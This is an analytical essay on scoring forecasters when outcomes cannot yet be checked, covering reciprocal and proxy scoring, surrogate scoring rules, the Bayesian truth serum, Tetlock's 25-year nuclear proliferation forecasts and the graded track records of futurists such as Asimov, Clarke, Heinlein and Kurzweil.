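Each forecaster's score is the squared difference between their forecast and the other group's median, so a lower score is better. Suppose the question is whether a treaty will still be in force in 2100, and the five members of one group say 20%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 70%. Their median is 35%. A member of the other group who said 40% scores 0.0025, and one who said 65% scores 0.09.

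The method relies on the argument that if the other group is competent and honest, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the right answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. If all three do the modelling and say 500 million, none of them can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But all three saying zero is also an equilibrium, as is all three saying 100 million, and both take less work.

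Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that everyone knows at least one forecaster will do the modelling whatever the others do. The other two can then win only by matching that person's answer, even if they don't know who it is. They must also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, and the prize must be worth the effort. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only equilibrium.

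It is plausible that a group of proud forecasters includes one hard worker, but much less plausible that careful work on AI risk leads everyone to the same number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the worried participants were still far apart after weeks of work. If the organisers had paid them for reciprocal accuracy, the participants' best strategy would have been to report the target group's median, whatever they believed themselves.

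Bad equilibria also occur in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. In one experiment, online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth, while people on a fixed wage were more honest. The comparison favoured the fixed wage because the game was unusually easy to manipulate and telling the truth took no effort. Karger and colleagues suggest making cheating harder by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring how forecasters reason and using more than two teams.

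They also give a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about the truth as well as the prize. She chooses her forecast *f* to minimise

α(*f* − θ)² + π(*f* − *f̄*)² + cost of effort

where θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her research gives her an unbiased but noisy estimate of θ. It is also her best guess of what other people's research will show, so she reports it, and a larger prize only makes her work harder.

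This result assumes that forecasters have no shared opinion before they start. If they have all read the same published estimate, a larger prize moves their forecasts towards it in the model. Suppose an honest forecaster would give that estimate the same weight as her own research. If everyone cares equally about matching and about the truth, the model implies that they will give their own research a weight of one third instead of one half. If they care nine times as much about matching, the weight falls to one eleventh.

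Forecasters also have a reason to hold back information that others lack. In Lehmann's example, a game rewards two players for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that her partner will, does better to write "lynx". Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the target is the team's median, so whoever finds the fact must persuade about half of the team that it matters.

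### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tried the method on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including the price of oil, new Covid cases in India and the temperature in Central Park. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to three groups of similar size. They analysed the forecasts of 1,284 participants, after excluding people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. One group competed for $100 prizes under Brier scoring, which the instructions described as rewarding closeness to the real outcome. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group could win $100 only through a lottery, regardless of accuracy.

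Participants gave a middle estimate for each quantity and the values they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The table shows the median error in each group, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and lower is better.

| Group | Error of middle estimate | Error of all five estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
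| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the middle estimates, rewarding people for matching the panel (reciprocal scoring) worked about as well as rewarding them for being right (Brier scoring), with p = 0.40 for the difference, and both worked better than no incentive. The reciprocal group also put in about as much effort, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey against 41 for the Brier group.

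The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on all five estimates together (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distances between each of the five estimates and the outcome, so it penalises people for admitting uncertainty and isn't a proper score. In the researchers' example, if a temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who estimated 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 gets an error of 1,125, while someone who wrote 80 five times gets 125. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so it could have done worse on this measure even if its uncertainty was justified.

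Lehmann's more serious objection is that the participants predicted a separate panel of proven forecasters, whom they had good reason to think more accurate than themselves, rather than one another. Someone who expects the panel to be right has almost the same incentive as someone scored on the outcome. Two equally skilled groups predicting each other might, for example, be better at colluding or more inclined to hold back what they alone knew. Lehmann also argues that paying only the top performers distorts incentives, and in this experiment only five people in each group won a prize.

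The objection is sound, and it limits what the experiment supports. Rewarding forecasters for matching a panel known to be accurate on a certain kind of question can produce good forecasts before the outcomes are known. The superforecasters had already proved accurate on questions like those in the experiment, but nobody has shown that any panel is accurate about human extinction.

### A test on questions without answers

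Karger and colleagues had used two real teams the year before. In August 2020 they asked about two dozen forecasters with excellent records to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, and paid them for matching the other team's median. They told the forecasters to imagine that the government adopted each policy at once and that everything else stayed the same, because a policy adopted in the normal way would also be a sign of how bad the epidemic was. The forecasters worked alone for four days and then with their teams for the rest of the two weeks.

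The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, with a combined estimate of more than 40,000. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost no lives that year. Later research on real policies supported some of these rankings, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure. Karger and colleagues reply that the imagined order was stricter than most real ones in the United States.

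This shows that the method can give stable answers, but not that the answers are accurate, since both teams could read the same epidemiological models and the same news. The teams also forecast total deaths assuming no sudden change of policy, and those forecasts can be checked. Their combined median for 2021 was 110,212, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September that year, the United States had already recorded almost 317,000.

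In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, although the difference averaged only about 15%. Seven people gave the reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

### Scoring against a stand-in for the truth

Proxy scoring needs only one group. It treats the crowd's combined forecast as if it were the truth, and scores each person by the squared distance from it. If *p* is a person's forecast and *c* is the crowd's,

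Proxy score = (*p* − *c*)²

A close relative is the expected Brier score, which Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, define as the average Brier score a person would get if the crowd's probabilities were correct:

Expected Brier score = *c*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *c*)*p*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)

In their example, a student gives himself a 15% chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of 2022, and a crowd of experts gives him 25%. If the crowd's figure is the true probability, his expected Brier score is 0.1975. Of that, 0.01 comes from his disagreement with the crowd and 0.1875 from the crowd's uncertainty. The second part is the same for everyone, so on a yes/no question, ranking people by expected Brier score gives the same order as ranking them by disagreement alone.

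Proxy scoring rewards honesty if the forecaster thinks the crowd is as likely to be too high as too low, because her own belief is then her best guess of the crowd's forecast. If she thinks the crowd leans low, she can expect a better score by reporting a lower probability than she believes. Lehmann describes a study of low-probability events in which proxy scoring improved accuracy over no incentive by about as much as Brier scoring did. This is encouraging for questions about rare disasters, which hardly ever happen during a study.

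Surrogate scoring corrects for a stand-in that is sometimes wrong. Suppose organisers can't see whether countries have secretly built a certain weapon, but have intelligence reports that miss 20% of real programmes and raise a false alarm about 10% of countries without one. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula that removes the resulting bias. Let *S*₁ be the Brier score a forecast would get if the true answer were yes and *S*₀ its score if the answer were no. Let *m* be the rate of missed cases and *a* the rate of false alarms. Then

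Score if the stand-in is yes = [(1 − *a*)*S*₁ − *mS*₀] / (1 − *m* − *a*)

Score if the stand-in is no = [(1 − *m*)*S*₀ − *aS*₁] / (1 − *m* − *a*)

For a forecast of 80%, *S*₁ is 0.04 and *S*₀ is 0.64. With *m* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, the forecaster gets (0.036 − 0.128)/0.7 = −0.13 if the report is yes and (0.512 − 0.004)/0.7 = 0.73 if it is no. Neither is a possible Brier score for this forecast, but their average is the score the forecaster would get if the truth were known. If the country has the weapon, the report is yes 80% of the time, and the average score is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04. If it doesn't, the report is yes 10% of the time, and the average is 0.1 × (−0.131) + 0.9 × 0.726 = 0.64.

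A poor stand-in makes the scores much noisier. If the reports were wrong 45% of the time in both directions, the same forecast would score −2.66 or 3.34. The average would still be right, but bringing its standard error down to 0.05 would take about 3,600 independent questions, compared with fewer than 50 for the better reports.

The error rates also have to be estimated. When the stand-in is another forecaster's answer, Liu and Chen estimate them from how often two or three forecasters agree, assuming that the forecasters' mistakes are independent. If the forecasters all copy the same flawed newspaper story, they always agree, and the method gives them an error rate of zero. For questions about extinction, there are no past cases from which to measure error rates either.

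The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is more favorable to minority opinions. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. People earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group collectively predicted. If 30% of experts say yes to a question and the typical prediction was 20%, those who said yes earn ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who said no earn ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People also earn points for predicting the split accurately. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so honest answers should be more common than predicted.

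According to Lehmann, researchers in most tests of the serum told people that honesty would pay but didn't explain how the serum worked. That assurance did make people more honest, but it would probably have done so with any scoring rule. In a study of energy prices, the serum would have given high scores to experts who forecast a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50%, and a negative score to anyone who forecast a rise in between. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods, and that they should have to work better than just asking people what they think, which usually works well.

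### Finding skilled forecasters early

An organiser can also measure how closely forecasters agree, without paying them for agreement, to identify the skilled ones before any questions resolve. This works surprisingly well on short-range questions.

Himmelstein and colleagues followed 175 people through five rounds of forecasts on the same events, including the 2020 US election, the price of Bitcoin and the spread of Covid. The correlation between their expected Brier scores and their real ones was 0.66. Luck on particular questions could explain some of that correlation, so the researchers split 11 of the questions into two sets in all 462 possible ways and checked whether agreement with the crowd on one set predicted accuracy on the other. The average correlation was 0.43, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

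Atanasov and Himmelstein ran a similar test with 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two random halves and used measures from one half to predict accuracy on the other. Background measures, such as intelligence tests, came from separate surveys.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
| --- | --- |
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
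| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.28 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |

(All the correlations are in the direction of better accuracy.) Closeness to the crowd therefore predicted accuracy much better than an intelligence test did, and most of its predictive value was available as soon as people had made their first forecasts.

Scoring forecasters against one another is better at finding bad forecasters than at picking out the very best. In the study by Himmelstein and colleagues, a single person with a top expected Brier score was about as accurate as the average forecast of a much larger random group, mainly because such people rarely made large errors. Averaging the forecasts of many such people was no better than averaging those of a large random crowd. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* also reports that small groups, or even single forecasters,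 chosen for intersubjective accuracy can come close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. An organiser with a small budget can therefore save money by this method, but shouldn't expect to find people who are more accurate than the crowd.

In *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) give forecasters ordinary scores on resolved questions and proxy scores, based on agreement with other forecasters, on open ones. Someone with ten resolved questions and forty open ones is therefore scored on all fifty. Lehmann reports that, in data from two past tournaments, this combined score predicted people's final accuracy better than their resolved questions alone did. The advantage was largest early on, when few questions had resolved. It also differed between the tournaments, because proxy scores barely predicted accuracy in one and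 predicted it extremely well in the other. Lehmann notes that the paper doesn't explain why, so an organiser can't tell in advance which result to expect.

A test can also identify skilled forecasters without a long tournament. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. It measures abilities such as reasoning from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and includes some real forecasting questions. The top 20% of people who took it forecast about as well as superforecasters. But a third of known superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so hiring only from the top quarter would have excluded them.

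In the Good Judgment Project and in the study by Himmelstein and colleagues, organisers rewarded people for being right, not for agreeing. Lehmann points out that rescoring such forecasts can't show how people would behave if they were rewarded for agreeing. Agreement is informative when people reach the same answer independently, but if they start trying to guess the consensus, a high score may reflect only how well they guessed it.

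### When one person is right and the crowd is wrong

Suppose three people forecast 20 questions. On 19 of them, the crowd's probabilities are exactly right. The last question is whether a country will abandon its fixed exchange rate within a year. The crowd says 5%, but Ines has studied the central bank's accounts and correctly puts the chance at 60%. She agrees with the crowd on the other 19 questions. Carl repeats the crowd's forecast on every question. Dana is careless and differs from the crowd by 10 percentage points on every question, giving 15% for the exchange rate.

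The table compares the forecasters' average proxy scores with the average squared gap between their forecasts and the true probabilities, which is the amount their errors add to their expected Brier scores. Lower is better in both columns.

| | Proxy score | Expected Brier penalty for errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carl, who repeats the crowd | 0 | 0.0151 |
| Dana, who is careless | 0.0100 | 0.0196 |
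| Ines, who sees the change coming | 0.0151 | 0 |

Ines is the best forecaster of the three but has the worst proxy score, because her single insight hurts her score more than Dana's carelessness on all 20 questions hurts Dana's. If Ines had disagreed with the crowd only once in 200 questions, her proxy score would have been 0.0015, much better than Dana's. An occasional dissent therefore has little effect on a score averaged over many ordinary questions, which helps explain why agreement works in tournaments. Someone whose reputation rests on one unpopular forecast about AI doesn't have those other questions to offset it.

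The damage is worse if Ines knows how she will be scored, because the crowd may then never hear what she has found. Suppose she is in a reciprocal contest and thinks there is a 10% chance that the other group will discover the same accounts and move its median from 5% to 60%. Her best report is 10.5%, the average of those two medians weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Readers would see a forecaster slightly more worried than the rest. If everyone in both groups had found the accounts but each thought nobody else had, they could all report about 5% and receive excellent scores.

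The Covid forecasts for 2021 are a real example of a shared error. If one forecaster in August 2020 had predicted 317,000 deaths and another 90,000, and the other team's median had been close to the combined figure of 110,212, the first forecaster's reciprocal penalty would have been about 100 times as large, even though the second forecast was much further from what happened. Similarly, if organisers in 1957 had scored Herbert Simon against chess players who thought that no computer would ever be champion, he would immediately have received a bad score for his claim about direction as well as for his ten-year deadline, though only the deadline deserved one.

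Defenders of agreement scores can reply that when the crowd is good, most lone dissenters are wrong, which is why closeness to the crowd predicts accuracy. If nine out of ten people who disagree sharply with a proven panel are mistaken, an organiser who must choose forecasters today should usually prefer those who agree with it. But this argument depends on the panel's record on similar questions. Karger and colleagues rely on that record when they say that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a group with strong track records. When the dispute is about whether superforecasters underestimate a new kind of risk, using their median as the target assumes that they do not.

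Contribution scores are better for dissenters. They measure how much accuracy the crowd would lose if one person left. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom agree. The dissenter may have information that the others lack, while any of the 19 could leave without much loss. If 19 people had said 5% about the exchange rate and Ines 60%, she would have raised the average from 5% to 7.75%. When the country then abandoned the fixed rate, the crowd's Brier score would have been 0.85 with her and 0.90 without her. Nobody can calculate a contribution score until the outcome is known.

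Before the outcome is known, organisers can ask each forecaster for two numbers, their own belief and a prediction of what others will say, and reward only the prediction. Ines could then give 60% for herself and 5% for the crowd without being penalised for honesty. She would have less reason to work on her own forecast, since it would go unrewarded, but the organiser would see it. Karger and colleagues describe a version for subjects with rival schools of thought, such as policy towards China, in which forecasters predict what each school will say. A sceptic about AI risk could use this version to show that he understands the worried camp without agreeing with it. A 2022 tournament on existential risks collected predictions of this kind, which allowed researchers to compare people's intersubjective accuracy with their own estimates of the risk.

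## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to forecasts decades ahead

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that resolved within months, while many questions about AI risk extend to 2100. Anyone who defers to them about 2100 is inferring that people who were more accurate over months or a few years will also be more accurate over decades.

How much we can infer about long-range accuracy from short-range accuracy depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose a forecaster's short-range accuracy is two standard deviations above average. If the correlation with accuracy over 25 years is 0.7, we should expect her long-range accuracy to be about 1.4 standard deviations above average, so she deserves much more trust than most people. If the correlation is 0.1, we should expect her to be only 0.2 standard deviations above average, and her short-range record hardly matters.

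### Why skill might fade, and why some might last

Sceptics doubt that short-range accuracy carries over, first because errors grow with time. A tiny mistake in the starting data ruins a weather simulation within weeks, and politics may be no more stable. Tetlock wrote in a 2015 book that the accuracy of the experts in his early research "declined toward chance five years out". Short and long questions may also reward different habits. Most things stay the same over three months, so a forecaster does well by following the news and expecting little change. Over thirty years, the same habit could miss the events that matter most. Tetlock and colleagues raise this worry about top forecasters, who may have adapted to a world of routine outcomes. Long-range forecasters also get little practice, since a person can learn from hundreds of one-month questions but will live to see the answers to only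 a few rounds of 25-year ones. The strictest sceptics attribute any apparent long-range skill to luck.

Defenders reply that some things change slowly and for known reasons. A structural engineer can say how the risk of a house sliding down a hill depends on the slope and the type of soil, even without knowing when it will slide. Sometimes the distant future is even easier to forecast than the near one. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports an example from the political scientist Daniel Treisman: the effect of economic development on democracy. In such cases a claim about direction can be sound even though a claim about timing would be guesswork.

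Much of the data that defenders can cite covers periods far shorter than decades. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reproduces unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser also thinks the phrase "toward chance" implies too steep a fall in accuracy. By the measure in Tetlock's 2005 book, experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years, and about 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years.

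Defenders also argue that giving a good record no weight would require certainty that some break with the past has wiped out all its value. This is true, but it only shows that the record deserves some weight, which could be tiny.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Tetlock and colleagues could test forecasts over a much longer period, because Tetlock had asked some experts in 1988 and 1997 about the next 25 years. These questions were a sideline to the study in his 2005 book, and the samples were small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The 34 participants in 1997 included 11 specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and nine in secession and border disputes. Participants gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, from Pakistan to Sweden, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself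 a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes.

The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects. If they had asked who would be president of the United States in 25 years, the sceptics would easily have been proved right, and if they had asked whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb, everyone would have looked skilful. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

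The researchers compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case a probability equal to the rate at which such events occurred in that period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better).

| Questions | No change | True frequency | Specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
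| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three periods, proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057 (p < 0.001). On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Everyone's errors grew with time, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

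Over 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists therefore weren't simply more alarmed or more relaxed than the others. One forecaster was right about the dates as well as the direction, writing in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves and that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

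In their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues measured how well the forecasts separated cases where the event happened from cases where it didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On nuclear proliferation, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border changes, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Treisman explains the difference by arguing that building a bomb requires a few well-understood conditions, whereas borders change for too many local reasons for anyone to master. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new subjects.

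The 25-year scores show less long-range success than they seem to. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, so the three countries account for five "yes" answers over 25 years. In four of those five cases, the event came within ten years of the forecast. The exception was the 1988 forecast about North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, and only four specialists took part in that forecast. Forecasters therefore earned their 25-year scores mostly by foreseeing events in the first decade and by not expecting bombs in countries that never built them. The p-value also overstates the evidence, because it treats 126 combinations of country, year and period as separate cases, although Pakistan's tests alone supply five of the ten "yes" answers.

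The study also tests the inference about superforecasters only indirectly. The specialists were slightly ahead at five years and further ahead at 25, as defenders of the inference would expect. But the researchers grouped people by profession and didn't check how the most accurate five-year forecasters did over 25 years. The people who did best knew the subject deeply, whereas superforecasters are mostly generalists. A reader could fairly cite this study as a reason to listen to specialists in a field with well-understood causes, but it gives much less support for relying on a good generalist's forecasts about 2100.

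### Disputed outcomes and near misses

When Tetlock and colleagues rescored these forecasts, they changed the outcome for every forecaster, whereas an expert who asks for partial credit for a near miss is asking to change only his own score.

The controversy adjustments covered cases where people could dispute what had happened. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but hadn't declared itself a nuclear power, so one adjustment counted it as one from 1988–93 instead of 1998. The five-year scores stayed at 0.02 for specialists and 0.03 for the others. Counting the border between China and India as changed worsened the 25-year border scores from 0.15 to 0.17 for both groups.

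The researchers' close-call adjustments treated events that nearly happened as if they had happened. Iran was the only case that the researchers and the colleagues they consulted judged at least moderately plausible. Specialists had given Iran an average of 52% over 25 years, and the other forecasters had given it 46%, so counting Iran as having acquired the bomb between 2008 and 2022 raised the specialists' advantage from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When the researchers imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired the bomb, everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists kept an advantage of 0.36. Counting Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan as having broken away made little difference to the border scores, and there was still no significant gap between specialists and the other forecasters.

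So the ranking doesn't depend on one close call. Tetlock and colleagues later warned that the specialists would soon lose their advantage if nuclear weapons spread from country to country through the Arab world and beyond, though by their own figures the weapons would have to spread further than in the scenario they had tested. Rescoring also can't show whether a specialist who gave Iran a 52% chance was early, wrong or unlucky.

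### What a nuclear war would have done to the scores

The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters put it at 13% and 18%. Tetlock and colleagues scored these forecasts against what happened and against two imagined histories.

| History | Specialists, Brier | Others, Brier | Specialists, log | Others, log |
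| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No nuclear war by 2022 (real) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

If either imagined war had happened, the group with the best record would have ended up with the worst. The researchers call this a logical truth, because a catastrophe always hurts the reputation of whichever group thought it less likely. A war by 2007 would have damaged the specialists most, since they would have done badly on both the ten-year and the 25-year questions.

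The real result is also weaker evidence than its Brier scores suggest. On average, specialists gave an 89% chance to a quarter-century without nuclear war, and the others gave 82%. The absence of nuclear war therefore favours the specialists by only 1.09 to 1, although their Brier score was about a sixth of the others'. A nuclear war at any time in those 25 years would have favoured the others by 1.6 to 1.

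Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophes because its heavy penalty for confident mistakes discourages forecasters from rounding a small risk down to zero. But that penalty applies only after a disaster, and in the real, peaceful history, the less worried group ranked first on the log score too.

### Reputational bets and Lakatosian scorecards

Sceptics can explain away the 25-year results by saying that the questions were easy and the period calm, and defenders by saying that specialists would have done better on borders with more time. Lack of time is a poor excuse, because it affected everyone and the proliferation specialists still came out ahead. Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists kept their advantage when only the three countries that went nuclear counted as hard cases, but this is a weak answer to the charge that the questions were easy. Counting only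 events that happened rewards anyone who gave high probabilities, including alarmists. More convincingly, the specialists also stayed ahead when the hard cases included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, none of which acquired the bomb.

To help settle such arguments, the researchers want the two sides to design the next study together and make reputational bets on it. Each side must first be able to state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. Each then predicts the size of the specialists' advantage and states its uncertainty. In their example, sceptics predict an advantage of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and defenders predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both predictions follow a bell curve, a result of 0.4, as in the proliferation data, would favour the defenders by about 800 to 1. A result of zero would favour the sceptics by less than 4 to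 1, because the defenders' wider prediction gives zero some probability too. A side that says long-range skill is impossible therefore takes the bigger risk, which seems right for such a sweeping claim.

Outside reviewers use the Lakatosian scorecards, which are meant to make the loser honour the bet, to grade each side on two measures. "Threat deflection" is how forcefully a side dismisses unwelcome results, and "generativity" is whether it makes new, testable predictions. A defender who blames the border results on haste gets credit for generativity by predicting how much accuracy would rise if specialists had more time. A sceptic fails if he calls every success a fluke and predicts nothing. The researchers admit that the grades are subjective, but expect the worst offenders to stand out. Reviewers could use the same scorecard for someone who says he was only early, by asking what he now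 predicts that someone who was simply wrong would not.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

A quicker way to study long-range forecasting is to find old forecasts and grade them now. Muehlhauser tried this for his 2019 review and found it difficult to learn much of value. Besides vague wording and missing probabilities, he found that some information needed for grading had disappeared or never existed. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two sources graders found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check them. Researchers also hadn't randomly assigned forecasting methods, so graders couldn't tell from a good record whether the method was responsible.

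Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but its graders mistakenly treated every forecast as a claim about timing, "this will first happen in about that year". A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The antennas were already in place in 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years, although it described 1985 correctly. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, close to the forecast, but the graders marked the forecast wrong because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. Forecasts that something would *not* happen often received a timing error of zero, though they had no timing to judge.

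Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. The study makes the opposite mistake to futurists who claim credit for an event no matter when it happens. A grader needs to determine whether a forecast is about when an event will happen or about conditions in a particular year before deciding what counts as a miss.

### How graders treated futurists who were late or early

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people could say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI might make this the most important century in history. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Spicer's *Automating Arb's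 Big Three Report* says a prediction earned two points if it was unambiguously right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was unambiguously wrong. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the totals for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns of the table show how much the middle grade affects the results.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, middle grade left out | Share right, middle grade counted as right |
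| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 39% |

Karnofsky concludes that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein were collectively mediocre but far from clueless as forecasters, though he concedes there is no clear benchmark for what counts as good. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also wrongly predicted that ground traffic would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Among the predictions that graders considered difficult, Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong.

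These totals are weak evidence about timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the average time span of the same author's dated predictions, and a writer could be marked wrong for missing a date he never gave. The middle grade could include a prediction that came true late, but it also covers vague ones, so the totals don't show how many were only late. Among difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four in the middle. He was right 83% of the time if the middle four are left out and 50% if they count as wrong. Grades also depend on the grader. When Spicer had an AI model grade one of Asimov's articles by the same rule, it gave the same score as Arb on seven of ten matching predictions.

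In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made long lists of predictions explicitly dated to 2009 and 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructs graders, for example, to mark a forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 as false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" as true or weakly true. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it rewards forecasters for giving vague dates. Karnofsky reports that graders found about as many true predictions as false ones for 2009. For 2019, they found almost three times as many false ones as true ones. Kurzweil's misses were mostly overoptimistic, and Karnofsky suggests that if AI does transform this century, Kurzweil will look prescient but a little early.

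Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 predictions as right, or 86%, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu quotes a breakdown by Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis, in which 12 of the 127 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would still be 78%. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and put its accuracy at 7%. So leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the disagreement must be about whether the predicted things happened at all. Lateness does matter a great deal by the standard Kurzweil applies to business. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports him saying that he began to study technological change because technology companies often fail by getting their timing wrong.

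Luu also follows one prediction over time. In 2001, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, he expected this by 2029, so the predicted date had moved 18 years later in 15 years. If a forecaster is right about the direction and a little too optimistic about speed, the time left until the predicted date should shrink, even if slowly.

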